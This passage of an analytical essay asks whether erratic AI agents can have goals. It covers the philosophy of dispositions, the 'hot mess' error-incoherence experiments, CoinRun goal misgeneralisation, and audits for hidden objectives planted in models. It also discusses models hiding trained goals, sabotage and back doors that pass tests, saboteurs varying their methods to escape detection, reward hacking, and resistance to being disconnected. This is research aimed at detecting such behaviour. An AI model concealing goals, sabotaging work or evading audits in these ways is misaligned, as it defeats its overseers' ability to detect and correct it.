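Dennett had written that the more irrationality we discover in something, the weaker our grounds for crediting it with any beliefs at all. Cherniak replies that this isn't true of an agent above the minimum level of rationality. Failing to draw a conclusion that would take a human longer than the universe will last doesn't count against someone's having beliefs, provided they draw enough of the easier ones. What counts as easy depends on the agent's abilities and memory. For example, someone who has in mind both that playing the trumpet angers the landlord and that they are playing the trumpet should realise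 that the landlord will be angry. If they haven't yet put the two thoughts together, failing to realise this is much less surprising.

If this is right, failures at long tasks are poor evidence that an agent has no goals. Cherniak says we should disregard failures at things an agent can't do, and a developer who makes an inability argument from incoherence is saying that the agent can't do long projects. If the sluice agent drops its canal survey because it can no longer recall why it began, we learn about its memory, not whether it has goals. We would have stronger evidence that it has no goals if it also chose at random between the wetland and the farms, because that decision is well within its abilities.

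Davidson and Cherniak disagree more sharply about inconsistent preferences. Suppose you prefer a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because each time the extra space seems worth the extra money. But you also prefer the small house to the large one, because that difference in price is too big, so your preferences are circular. Davidson doubted that we could say clearly what would convince us that someone had circular preferences at a single time. Cherniak thinks people often speak and act in ways best explained by their having such preferences. One reason is that they recall different beliefs in different kinds of situation, so they rarely think of the conflicting ones together.

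In a 1982 essay on irrationality, Davidson divides the mind into overlapping parts, each more consistent than the whole, to explain how one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. So an interpreter who finds an agent incoherent overall still has to check whether parts of it are consistent. The sluice agent's short decisions could be one such part.

Some philosophers think that nothing in the concept of belief limits how irrational a believer can be, but Bergamaschi Ganapini argues in *Belief's Minimal Rationality* that beliefs necessarily keep some rationality. Even if there is a minimum level of rationality, an agent that fails only at long projects can be well above it.

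### Goals as dispositions

On the rival view, a goal is an internal state or disposition that an agent can have even while something stops it from showing. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, gives the example that having a belief involves being disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. Philosophers have mostly used simpler examples, such as glass, to work out how dispositions work.

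On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in those conditions. A glass that would break if someone struck it is disposed to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out two kinds of counterexample.

In an example due to Johnston and Bird, somebody packs a fragile glass in protective material. The glass wouldn't break if struck, yet it seems to be as fragile as before. The packing is called a mask because it blocks the process by which a blow would break the glass, without changing the glass itself.

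In the other example, from Martin, a device called an electro-fink is attached to a dead wire and makes the wire live when something is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so the simple analysis counts it as live already, but it isn't. A device that works in reverse could make a live wire dead at the moment of contact. Unlike a mask, which only hides a disposition, a fink changes it.

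A glass wrapped in packing is still fragile, even though the packing keeps it from breaking. If goals are like fragility, the sluice agent might likewise have the goal of flooding the whole valley, even though its forgetfulness keeps it from doing so. Its abandoned canals would then be as poor a guide to its goals as the packed glass's survival is to whether the glass is fragile.

Choi and Gundersen deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it has a different disposition, which is to break when struck *without the packing*. But this makes little difference to anyone who has to handle the glass, because Choi and Gundersen agree with their opponents that it will break if somebody takes off the packing and strikes it. Similarly, an agent that is disposed to flood the valley whenever its memory doesn't fail is a problem for the farmers if somebody is about to improve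 its memory.

A more awkward difference is that packing is outside the glass, while forgetfulness is part of the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask one of its dispositions. Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another built-in property that would destroy this structure if anything struck the object. He says the object isn't fragile. Clarke, Ashwell and others have criticised this view, and Ashwell has applied the question to desires. If Choi is right, an agent whose own nature always makes it drop long projects isn't disposed to finish them, and we shouldn't describe it as having a masked disposition to cause a flood. It could still be disposed to take each first step towards one.

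Manley and Wasserman avoid some of these problems by saying that an object has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of possible cases. Similarly, this report defines a goal by what a system tends to bring about across varied situations. On this account, a system's failures with today's memory and tools needn't settle whether it has a goal, because they cover only some of the relevant cases. But there may be infinitely many cases, and it's very hard to say what a proportion of them would be or how to weigh likely cases against remote ones.

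Changing an agent can change its goals as well as reveal them. Lewis mentions in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. A glass packed in padding and an annealed glass might both survive a fall, but the packed glass will be as fragile as ever once someone unpacks it. Anyone who claims that an agent has a masked goal needs evidence that the agent still has the goal and that something is keeping it from showing in the agent's behavior, as padding keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

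Evidence of a desire needn't come from completed actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Normally she will make some, but if she can't, she will still feel the urge, keep thinking about tea and find its absence unpleasant. Milligan reports in *Whimsical Desires* that Galen Strawson goes further and separates desires from any disposition to act publicly. Strawson may be right about desire in general, but a desire that could never affect what the sluice agent did wouldn't matter to the farmers.

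### Weakness of will

People often keep goals that they fail to act on. Someone may smoke for 20 years while wanting to stop the whole time. Some philosophers have found such failures puzzling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Plato's Socrates denied that anyone would continue on their present course if they knew or believed a better one was open to them.

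Davidson thinks people do act against their own judgement. His example is a man who moves a fallen branch from a park path into a hedge so nobody will trip on it. On the tram home, the man realises that the branch may stick out of the hedge and still be a danger. He judges that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble. He goes back anyway, even though he still wants to save time. He has a reason for going back, so his action is intentional. It is irrational because he also holds that he should act on his judgement of what is best, and he ignores this principle.

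Weakness of will can mean acting against one's best judgement or being too quick to revise a resolution. *What in the world is weakness of will?* draws this distinction and attributes the second idea to Holton. The sluice agent seems closer to the second. Its abandoned projects could be like those of someone who starts learning Greek every January and gives up by February.

We credit that person with a lasting wish to learn Greek because they keep coming back to it. If they tried Greek one year, pottery the next and then chess, we might think they had no long-term goal, or perhaps a goal of trying new things. So we need to know what the agent's abandoned projects were for. If nearly all of them would have brought more water to the wetland, the agent looks like someone who has a lasting aim but struggles to follow through. If half of them would have drained it, the comparison with weakness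 of will gives us no reason to think the projects shared a single aim.

Davidson's account also limits the comparison. He distinguishes holding inconsistent attitudes at the same time from holding different ones at different times, and only the first raises his puzzle. An agent that wanted a canal last week and wants a road now may simply have changed its mind. He also agrees with Aristotle that nobody could habitually act against their own best judgement, because an agent must usually reason and act in line with a judgement to have it. An interpretationist might therefore accept that a person who sometimes fails to act on a goal still has it, but deny that an agent has a goal if it has never acted on it. Someone who thinks goals are dispositions can say that such an agent has the goal, but needs evidence other than its failures.

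### When behaviour becomes orderly

Suppose someone gives the sluice agent a notebook, and the agent starts finishing its projects. It digs a canal, buys two farms and floods them.

Someone who thinks of goals as dispositions might say that the agent had wanted this all along and the notebook just removed an obstacle. But the notebook could also have created the disposition while revealing it, as an electro-fink does, for instance if its first page was a guide to restoring marshes. We could check this by giving blank notebooks to this agent and to others. If only this agent floods the farms, guided by nothing but its own notes, the goal probably came from the agent.

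For an interpretationist, the answer depends on how well the goal would have predicted the agent's behaviour before anyone gave it the notebook. Dennett holds that we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but he insists that its success or failure would be objective even if nobody adopted it. If assuming that the agent wanted a marsh would have predicted its short choices and the first fortnight of each project better than the alternatives, then the agent already had the goal and people had missed it. Followers of Davidson could also reinterpret the agent's past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains that, for him, interpretation is always ongoing, and later evidence can lead to a better reading of earlier behaviour. For example, an abandoned survey that first looked aimless may, months later, look like the start of a canal.

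If no such pattern existed, an interpretationist should say that the agent has acquired a new goal. In that case the thesis was wrong about the earlier agent, whose incoherence did bear on its goals because its long projects were too scattered for it to have any long-range goal, harmful or harmless. A defender of the thesis should concede this and claim only that failing at long tasks doesn't show that an agent's projects are this scattered.

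The concession barely helps the farmers. They could be certain that the agent has no long-range goal today and still think there is a 10% chance it will have a harmful one once it can keep a project going. Its random behaviour now is no evidence of which goal that will be. An interpretationist who has found no goals therefore still has to ask which ones will appear when the agent's behaviour becomes orderly.

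The short choices are the best place to start, though 20 choices of the same kind fit many different goals. An agent that always sends water to the wetland might want to keep the wetland wet, to keep the farms dry or to spread marsh everywhere. Dennett makes a similar point about a thermostat, whose mechanism could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. As a device gains more ways to sense and affect its surroundings, fewer interpretations fit it. We could likewise narrow down the agent's goal by giving it an afternoon of more varied short decisions, such as what to do with the water when the wetland is already full, or whether to drain another marsh to help this one.

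An interpretationist could set aside the question about later goals only if the agent's behaviour never became orderly. That might be a reasonable hope if Sohl-Dickstein is right that more intelligent entities are less coherent.

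## Experiments that split AI errors into consistent and inconsistent parts

Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour tends to serve one consistent set of goals. If this is true of AI, incoherence does bear on goals, because more capable systems would be less likely to pursue a single wrong aim with great competence. He also thought that incoherence would be easier to spot than a hidden goal. A coherent system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with human interests, but an incoherent system would be visibly incoherent throughout its development.

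Sohl-Dickstein's evidence in 2023 was a survey of 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people ranked every entry by intelligence and six ranked every entry by coherence (one person both wrote a list and ranked). Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked by both qualities. Among living creatures, among AI models and among organisations, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

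The rankers mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question covered several things, including how well a single fixed objective would explain the entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A company with a hundred unrelated products does badly on the first but may do fine on the second. Simple creatures also have an advantage, since it's easier to say what they are after. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that clever creatures might look incoherent only because people don't understand their plans, and he called the survey a pilot.

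An incoherent system can still be powerful. Langosco, replying in a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, would rather ask how much influence a system has on its environment. Humans are incoherent, yet they build roads and helicopters. Sohl-Dickstein's essay accounts for this by defining effective capability as roughly total capability times the fraction applied coherently. By that formula, an agent that applies 30% of its 100 units of capability coherently is three times as effective as an agent that has 10 units and applies all 10 coherently.

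### Scoring consistency

After the survey, which measured opinions, Sohl-Dickstein joined Hägele and colleagues in looking for the same pattern in how AI models behave. They split error into bias² and variance. Statisticians usually estimate these by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and gave it the same task repeatedly, so their variance measures how much one model's attempts differ from each other.

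We can write each answer to a multiple-choice question as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the option the model chose and a 0 for each of the others. Suppose the correct answer is A, so the target is (1, 0, 0, 0), and four models each answer the question 30 times.

| Answers in 30 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
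| A 12 times, B 18 times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| A 12 times; B, C and D 6 times each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A 29 times, B once | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.97 |

In the third row, the average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). It differs from the target by 0.6 on A and by 0.2 on each of the others, so bias² is 0.36 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.48. The variance is the average squared distance between single attempts and that average answer, which comes to 0.72. The models in the second and third rows are right equally often, but the second-row model makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, so it gets a lower score.

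The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the same split:

error = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)]

Here y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities the model gives in one attempt, f̄ is the geometric average over attempts, and E is the ordinary average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second is the variance. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. They found similar patterns with both versions.

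They did this work in the summer of 2025, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tests included:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real software problems. The score for each attempt is a list of the automated tests that its code passes and fails.
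- Questionnaires on matters such as whether the model would accept being disconnected, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

Each model made at least 30 attempts at each task. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers ran three attempts with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. They checked that 30 attempts were enough for stable averages across a whole test, though not necessarily for every question. They also let the frontier models give a probability for each option instead of choosing one, so that their answers could reflect uncertainty.

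### Longer reasoning

In the clearest result, Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found higher error-incoherence in the groups with longer reasoning. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions an agent took on SWE-bench. The open-ended safety questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied in meaning, and longer reasoning generally went with more variation.

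Difficulty could explain this, since models reason for longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong. So the researchers also compared attempts at the *same* question, splitting them into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because models used the extra reasoning to catch mistakes.

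Comparing attempts at the same question rules out the simplest version of the difficulty explanation, but a critic has suggested another version. For many questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument could lead to any of them. Suppose a chemistry question has an obvious rule that points to C, and A and D look right only after a page of algebra. The question itself would then make short attempts cluster on C and long ones scatter, whoever was doing the reasoning.

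Error-incoherence can also rise without any fall in bias, the consistent part of the error. If bias² stays at 1 while variance rises from 1 to 9, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. On GPQA, both kinds of error rose with reasoning length, but variance rose faster. So even if all of the bias came from an unwanted goal, which is very unlikely on a science test, the result wouldn't show that long reasoning had weakened that goal.

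### Larger models

The hot mess theory predicts that more capable models will be less coherent, but the evidence is mixed. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters (weights), and grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On easy questions, bigger models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bigger models made fewer errors on every group of questions. As size increased, bias fell about equally fast on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

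The pattern on the hardest MMLU questions also appeared in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that Gemma's error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the fifth. It criticizes the "Hot Mess" abstract for selectively emphasizing the settings in which larger models were more incoherent.

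One of the researchers replied that two of their three kinds of evidence showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. But those two were the survey and an experiment with very small models that predict the steps of an algorithm. The experiments on ordinary language models give the theory little support, though they do support the weaker claim that larger models' errors weren't reliably more consistent. Hägele and colleagues themselves describe the relationship as inconsistent in their blog post.

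The idea is compatible with AI companies' efforts to make agents that stay on track for longer, although a commenter on the critique found it absurd because of those efforts. A model can become far more reliable while its remaining errors become more scattered. If bias² falls from 50 to 2 while variance falls from 50 to 8, the total error drops from 100 to 10 and error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An inability argument depends on the total error, because the agent has to fail often enough to be harmless, so a high share of variance does not support the argument if the total is small.

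### A model trained to act as an optimiser

The experiment with small models was an attempt to find out whether a system learns the right objective before it learns to pursue an objective reliably. Hägele and colleagues used a simple mathematical valley with four dimensions:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The bottom of the valley is at b, and the matrix A determines how steep it is in each direction. The researchers wrote a program that walks downhill in steps of a fixed size. They recorded 20,000 of its walks and trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict the next step. Then they used each model to generate walks of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Bias measured how far the average end point was from the bottom, and variance measured how widely the end points were scattered.

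Both the consistent part of the error (bias) and the inconsistent part (variance) fell as the models got bigger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues take this to suggest that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long series of actions. If future AI systems develop in the same way, their failures will tend to look like accidents.

According to the critique, the smaller models were biased because they lacked ability. After a certain number of steps, they could no longer follow the correct path and stagnated. Their average end point was wrong, but that is no reason to think they were aiming for it, just as a walker who collapses halfway up a mountain was not aiming for that spot. One of the researchers found this objection confusing, because a propensity is just a tendency to behave in some way, and a lack of ability can cause such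 a tendency. But if bias includes the effects of inability, a fall in bias could simply reflect an increase in skill.

The experiment also can't show how often training produces misaligned goals, where a system learns to aim at something that only resembles what the developer wanted. All of the training walks led to the bottom of one valley, so the data contained no other destination for the models to learn.

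The same researcher defended the use of toy systems by arguing that trends in a model's training error often extrapolate from tiny models to very large ones. That is a fair argument for extrapolating a single quantity across model sizes. But inferring an AI agent's goals from the scatter of end points in a valley also requires moving from one quantity to a different one.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to fixed rules, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. The critique's reply is that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. As with Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals, the number of possible systems is little evidence of which ones training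 will produce. One of the researchers accepted the comparison and said it was the point, since every useful property takes work to instil. That's reasonable, but developers are putting a lot of work into making agents pursue objectives over long tasks.

### What remains after averaging

Two other results count against using incoherence as evidence about goals. One comes from an experiment with ensembling, which means combining several attempts at the same problem. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. When they averaged E attempts, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts, and the bias didn't change. Error-incoherence therefore becomes:

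variance / (variance + E × bias²)

For example, a model with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9 has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and its answers look erratic. Averaging nine attempts lowers the error-incoherence to 0.5, and averaging 81 lowers it to 0.1, without any change to the model's weights. The consistent error that remains was there from the start, but the scatter made it hard to see.

A consistent error on a science test is probably just a false belief about chemistry. But if an agent had a slight, consistent tendency towards some unwanted outcome, averaging its attempts would preserve that tendency and remove the unreliability that had kept it from having much effect. A scaffold that combines attempts can therefore make an incoherent system coherent while preserving whatever tendency it already had.

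Hägele and colleagues point out that ensembling, which averages several attempts at a task, is often impractical for agents because many actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone. But they expect other kinds of error correction to reduce incoherence too. An agent could at least compare several plans before acting on one.

The other result is a warning about training objectives. The researchers divide bias into two parts:

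bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first part is how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective. The second is how far that objective departs from what the developer intended. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in their experiments, since everybody wanted the correct answer to each test question. They worry that if developers specify the objective badly, the second part would come to make up most of the error as models improved, because variance and the first part would both shrink towards zero.

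Suppose a company wants its customer service agent to solve problems but trains it to get high ratings from customers. The agent can get high ratings by promising refunds that the company will never pay. An early version is so erratic that these false promises barely stand out among its other errors. If bias_spec is 1, bias_mesa is 2 and variance is 9, the total error is (1 + 2)² + 9 = 18 and error-incoherence is 0.5. After more training, bias_mesa falls to 0.2 and variance to 0.09. The total error is now about 1.5, error-incoherence is about 0.06, and most of the error comes from the objective the company chose.

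So even Hägele and colleagues, who produced the hot mess results, don't treat today's incoherence as evidence against this kind of wrong goal. Their prediction of accidents is about goals that nobody trained for. In their blog post, they say that coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem. They recommend relatively more research on it and on reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developer wanted.

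### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would score almost 1 even though it would hardly ever go wrong. According to the critique, that score does not rule out a model that coherently pursues goals contrary to human interests.

One of the researchers replied that this would still be a much better position to be in, because when such a model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal wouldn't be consistent from one instance to the next. The last row of the multiple-choice table is a counterexample. That model is right 29 times out of 30 and chooses B the other time. If a model gives the correct answer with probability p and the same wrong answer otherwise, then under the squared-error version of the measure its error-incoherence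 is:

2p(1 − p) / 2(1 − p) = p

If a system makes only one kind of mistake, and makes it at random, its incoherence score equals its accuracy. An agent that sabotaged one attempt in 30 at random, always in the same way, would score 0.97, even though it would be working towards the same bad outcome every time it misbehaved. If some feature of the task triggered the sabotage, repeated attempts at that task would all go wrong, and the measure would correctly count this as bias. But the measure counts rare misbehaviour with no fixed trigger as variance, however uniform that misbehaviour is.

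Randomness can also be useful. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, and a commenter on the critique added that a language model that always produced the same story would be little use for creative writing. Both a good player and a good storyteller would seem incoherent if measured against a fixed target. A saboteur that wanted to avoid leaving a pattern would also have a reason to vary its methods. This objection doesn't affect the results on GPQA, where each question has one correct answer, but it makes them harder to apply to open-ended work.

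Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that models' answers vary more on complex tasks but denies that this supports conclusions about how organisations should govern AI. The measure requires a well-defined target, such as the answer to a test question, and much real work doesn't have one. Kinne is most concerned about "epistemic drift", in which a model's outputs stay consistent with each other while gradually moving away from the facts. (Kinne founded a company that sells a method for detecting this.) The split would count drift as bias if the facts were known, but organisations often won't have them. An agent with a hidden goal on an open-ended project presents the same problem, because nobody has a list of the correct actions to compare with its own.

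According to *From drift to hot mess failures*, much of the dispute arose because "coherence" has several meanings. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single attempt are related.

An agent could be consistent within each attempt but not between attempts. For example, it might pick a different unwanted project each time it runs, such as copying itself in one run and stealing money in the next, and pursue each one competently to the end. Every run would be dangerous, but the agent would get a high score for error-incoherence, just like an agent that made random mistakes.

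The researchers revised their blog post after the criticism, and one of them apologised for putting it together so hastily. They now use the term "error-incoherence" and have added a section on the framework's limits. They had earlier written that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence", a claim about unity of purpose. They now write only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors, which is much closer to what they measured. They still hold their main conclusion, that the results give some reason to expect accidents from future AI systems more than the steady pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

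### Would a capable system with a wrong goal err consistently?

David Johnston gave the best defence of that conclusion, in the discussion of the critique. He started from a common worry about advanced AI, that capabilities will generalise further than alignment. In an unfamiliar situation, a model with this problem would still be good at achieving things but would no longer be trying to do what its developer wanted.

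Johnston argues that a competent model with a wrong objective should fail in mostly consistent ways, because it would know the best way to achieve that objective and would have no reason to act at random unless randomness worked at least as well. If capabilities don't generalise further than alignment, a model in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to be confused, and there is no reason to expect its mistakes to be consistent. Scattered failures in a very capable model are therefore some evidence against its having a coherent wrong goal.

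This is sound as reasoning about evidence, provided that the model would have acted on the wrong goal in the task where we observed the errors. It generalizes the case of the accounting agent whose errors favour a supplier about half the time. That case needs the same proviso.

In most of the experiments, a model's errors would be about equally scattered whether or not it had a harmful goal. A model that wanted to gain influence, or to sabotage its developer's research, would have no reason to choose B over C on a GPQA chemistry question, so scattered errors there are almost no evidence against such a goal. SWE-bench is a more natural place for sabotage, but the researchers recorded only which tests the code passed. An agent that put the same back door into every program without breaking any tests would add nothing to the measured bias.

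The safety questionnaires are more relevant. On one question about being disconnected, Hägele and colleagues show that Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every attempt. Suppose a model with a firm aim of avoiding disconnection would choose the self-preserving option 90% of the time, and a model with no leaning would choose it half the time. An even split over 30 attempts would then be about 4.5 million times more likely from the model with no leaning. The inconsistency here is evidence against a firm aim of avoiding disconnection, or at least against one that the model would express when asked. But Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, and questionnaire answers are only a rough guide to what a model would do.

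Johnston also considers a model that picks an objective at random and then pursues it. He thinks this would be unstable, because a model that forgets what it was doing yesterday is likely to pick a different objective today and end up flailing. This is plausible for an agent with no lasting memory, but an agent that writes its plan in a file can pick an objective once and return to it each day. The file could make each run coherent even if different runs pursue different objectives.

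One of the researchers says that a model deliberately hiding its goals falls clearly under bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. But according to the critique, this describes the model when it finally acts, and during the tests it might look friendly and make the same scattered mistakes as any other model.

Johnston's argument is about *capable* systems, so it is of limited use to a developer who argues that an agent is safe because it can't manage long tasks. Scattered failures are surprising in a competent agent with a wrong goal, because it could have pursued that goal more effectively, but they are unsurprising in an agent that can't keep a project going, whatever its goals are. Johnston thinks a well-calibrated account of the paper would call it "extremely weak evidence" that confusion will be a more common failing than scheming in much more capable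 AI. That seems about right for future systems, and the case for drawing conclusions about the goals of today's unreliable agents is weaker still.

Researchers could get better evidence by finding out why individual attempts go wrong. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests intervening on an agent that has taken a harmful action. Suppose an agent reads at the start of a long job that one database holds the only copy of some medical records, and hours later it deletes that database to free up space. The researchers could restart the agent from just before the deletion and remind it what the database holds. If it now leaves the database alone, it had lost track of that information, and its values may be fine.

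In other cases the agent never had the warning because it didn't look for one. The researchers could then prompt it to check for hazards before acting. If it has every chance to check, sees the warning, and still deletes the records, the problem is more likely to be its values. The post predicts that the two interventions would fix the large majority of failures, and that lost information accounts for most of the rise in incoherence over long tasks. If so, that rise mostly reflects how well models retain information. To learn about their goals, researchers would have to study the failures that remain when the agent has the information it needs.

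## Experiments in which goals and competence come apart

Hägele and colleagues didn't know what goals, if any, their models had, so they couldn't check whether models with good goals erred differently from models with bad ones. Other researchers have chosen or planted a goal themselves, so they can compare it with the one the system's successes and failures suggest.

### An agent that ran past the coin

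CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on this game with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent was still good at getting through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

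Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In an unfamiliar setting, the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, whereas an agent with a capability failure does nothing sensible. The key-collecting agent that Thorstad discusses comes from the same set of experiments.

On the training levels, an agent with the goal of getting coins and an agent with the goal of going right would have behaved identically, so even a perfect score couldn't show which goal the agent had learned. Success on the new levels is also weak evidence, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and the standard agent got it about 59% of the time. Suppose an agent pursuing coins would get 95% of them. One collected coin would then favour the coin goal by only 1.6 to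 1, while one missed coin would favour the rival goal by about 8 to 1.

It's also hard to say which goal the agent had learned instead. Going right and going to the wall were the same thing in training, so Langosco and colleagues made a wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But a second trained part of the agent, which estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates when the character was at the wall. Even in this very small system, the part that chose the actions and the part that evaluated them had learned different goals.

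A small change in the training levels changed what the agent pursued. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of those levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it on the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level pursued coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares two explanations of the path τ that a system takes:

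goal-directed: p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

mechanical: p(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

Here η is how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If a system scores badly and the goal-directed explanation fits its path better, it has a wrong goal. This is close to Dennett's requirement that crediting something with a goal should help us predict what it does. The researchers tested the method on a grid small enough for them to calculate everything.

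| What the system did in the test | Probability that it was goal-directed |
| --- | --- |
| Reached the target wherever it was | 99.99% |
| Went reliably to where the target used to be | 99.99% |
| Had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere | 6.7% |

The system with the right goal and the system with the wrong one got the same score, so their competence showed that each had a goal but not which one. The system that got stuck supports the objection that incoherent systems may have no goals, because its aimless path was good evidence that it wasn't pursuing anything. However, it was aimless within a single short walk, whereas an agent that works sensibly for an hour and then loses track would probably look goal-directed for most of that hour. The method isn't currently practical for such an agent, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex settings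 and it's hard to say how plausible each possible goal was initially.

Making a system more competent can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring those results. Better predictions would probably reduce its capability failures. But if the scoring is systematically wrong, better predictions also help the agent achieve the wrong results.

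CoinRun shows that an agent can competently pursue an unintended goal, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers designed the training levels so that the agent couldn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level. An agent that runs to the right is also very different from one that wants to harm people.

### Searching for a planted goal

Few tests of language models are as clean as moving a coin. Researchers have instead trained models to have a hidden goal or habit, then asked other people to find it. This search is called an alignment audit. Auditors investigate what a model tends to do and why, using simulated scenarios, usage records and study of its internals.

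In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a goal related to reward hacking and trained it to keep the goal secret. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

People can't play this game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea and sometimes lost track of where they were in a long investigation. Here too, a scaffold made unreliable agents much more effective. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

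The keys to winning were a search of the model's training data by meaning and a set of interpretability tools, which are methods for studying what happens inside a model. In another investigation, an agent using such tools came to suspect that its target recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with it. The success rates may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers developed and tested them on the same game.

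Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether methods that find one planted goal also find others. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a subtle preference for one country's interests or an aim of making users emotionally attached. They planted each behaviour by training on either demonstrations of it or documents describing it. They combined each approach with two methods of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

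| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words were chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Results from a standard set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

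Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest models to audit, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and started from the same model, so an audit that finds nothing may reflect the training more than the goal.

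Some behaviours appear only if the investigator happens to ask the right question. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When the investigator could make the model write users' messages, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

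### When erratic models look like saboteurs

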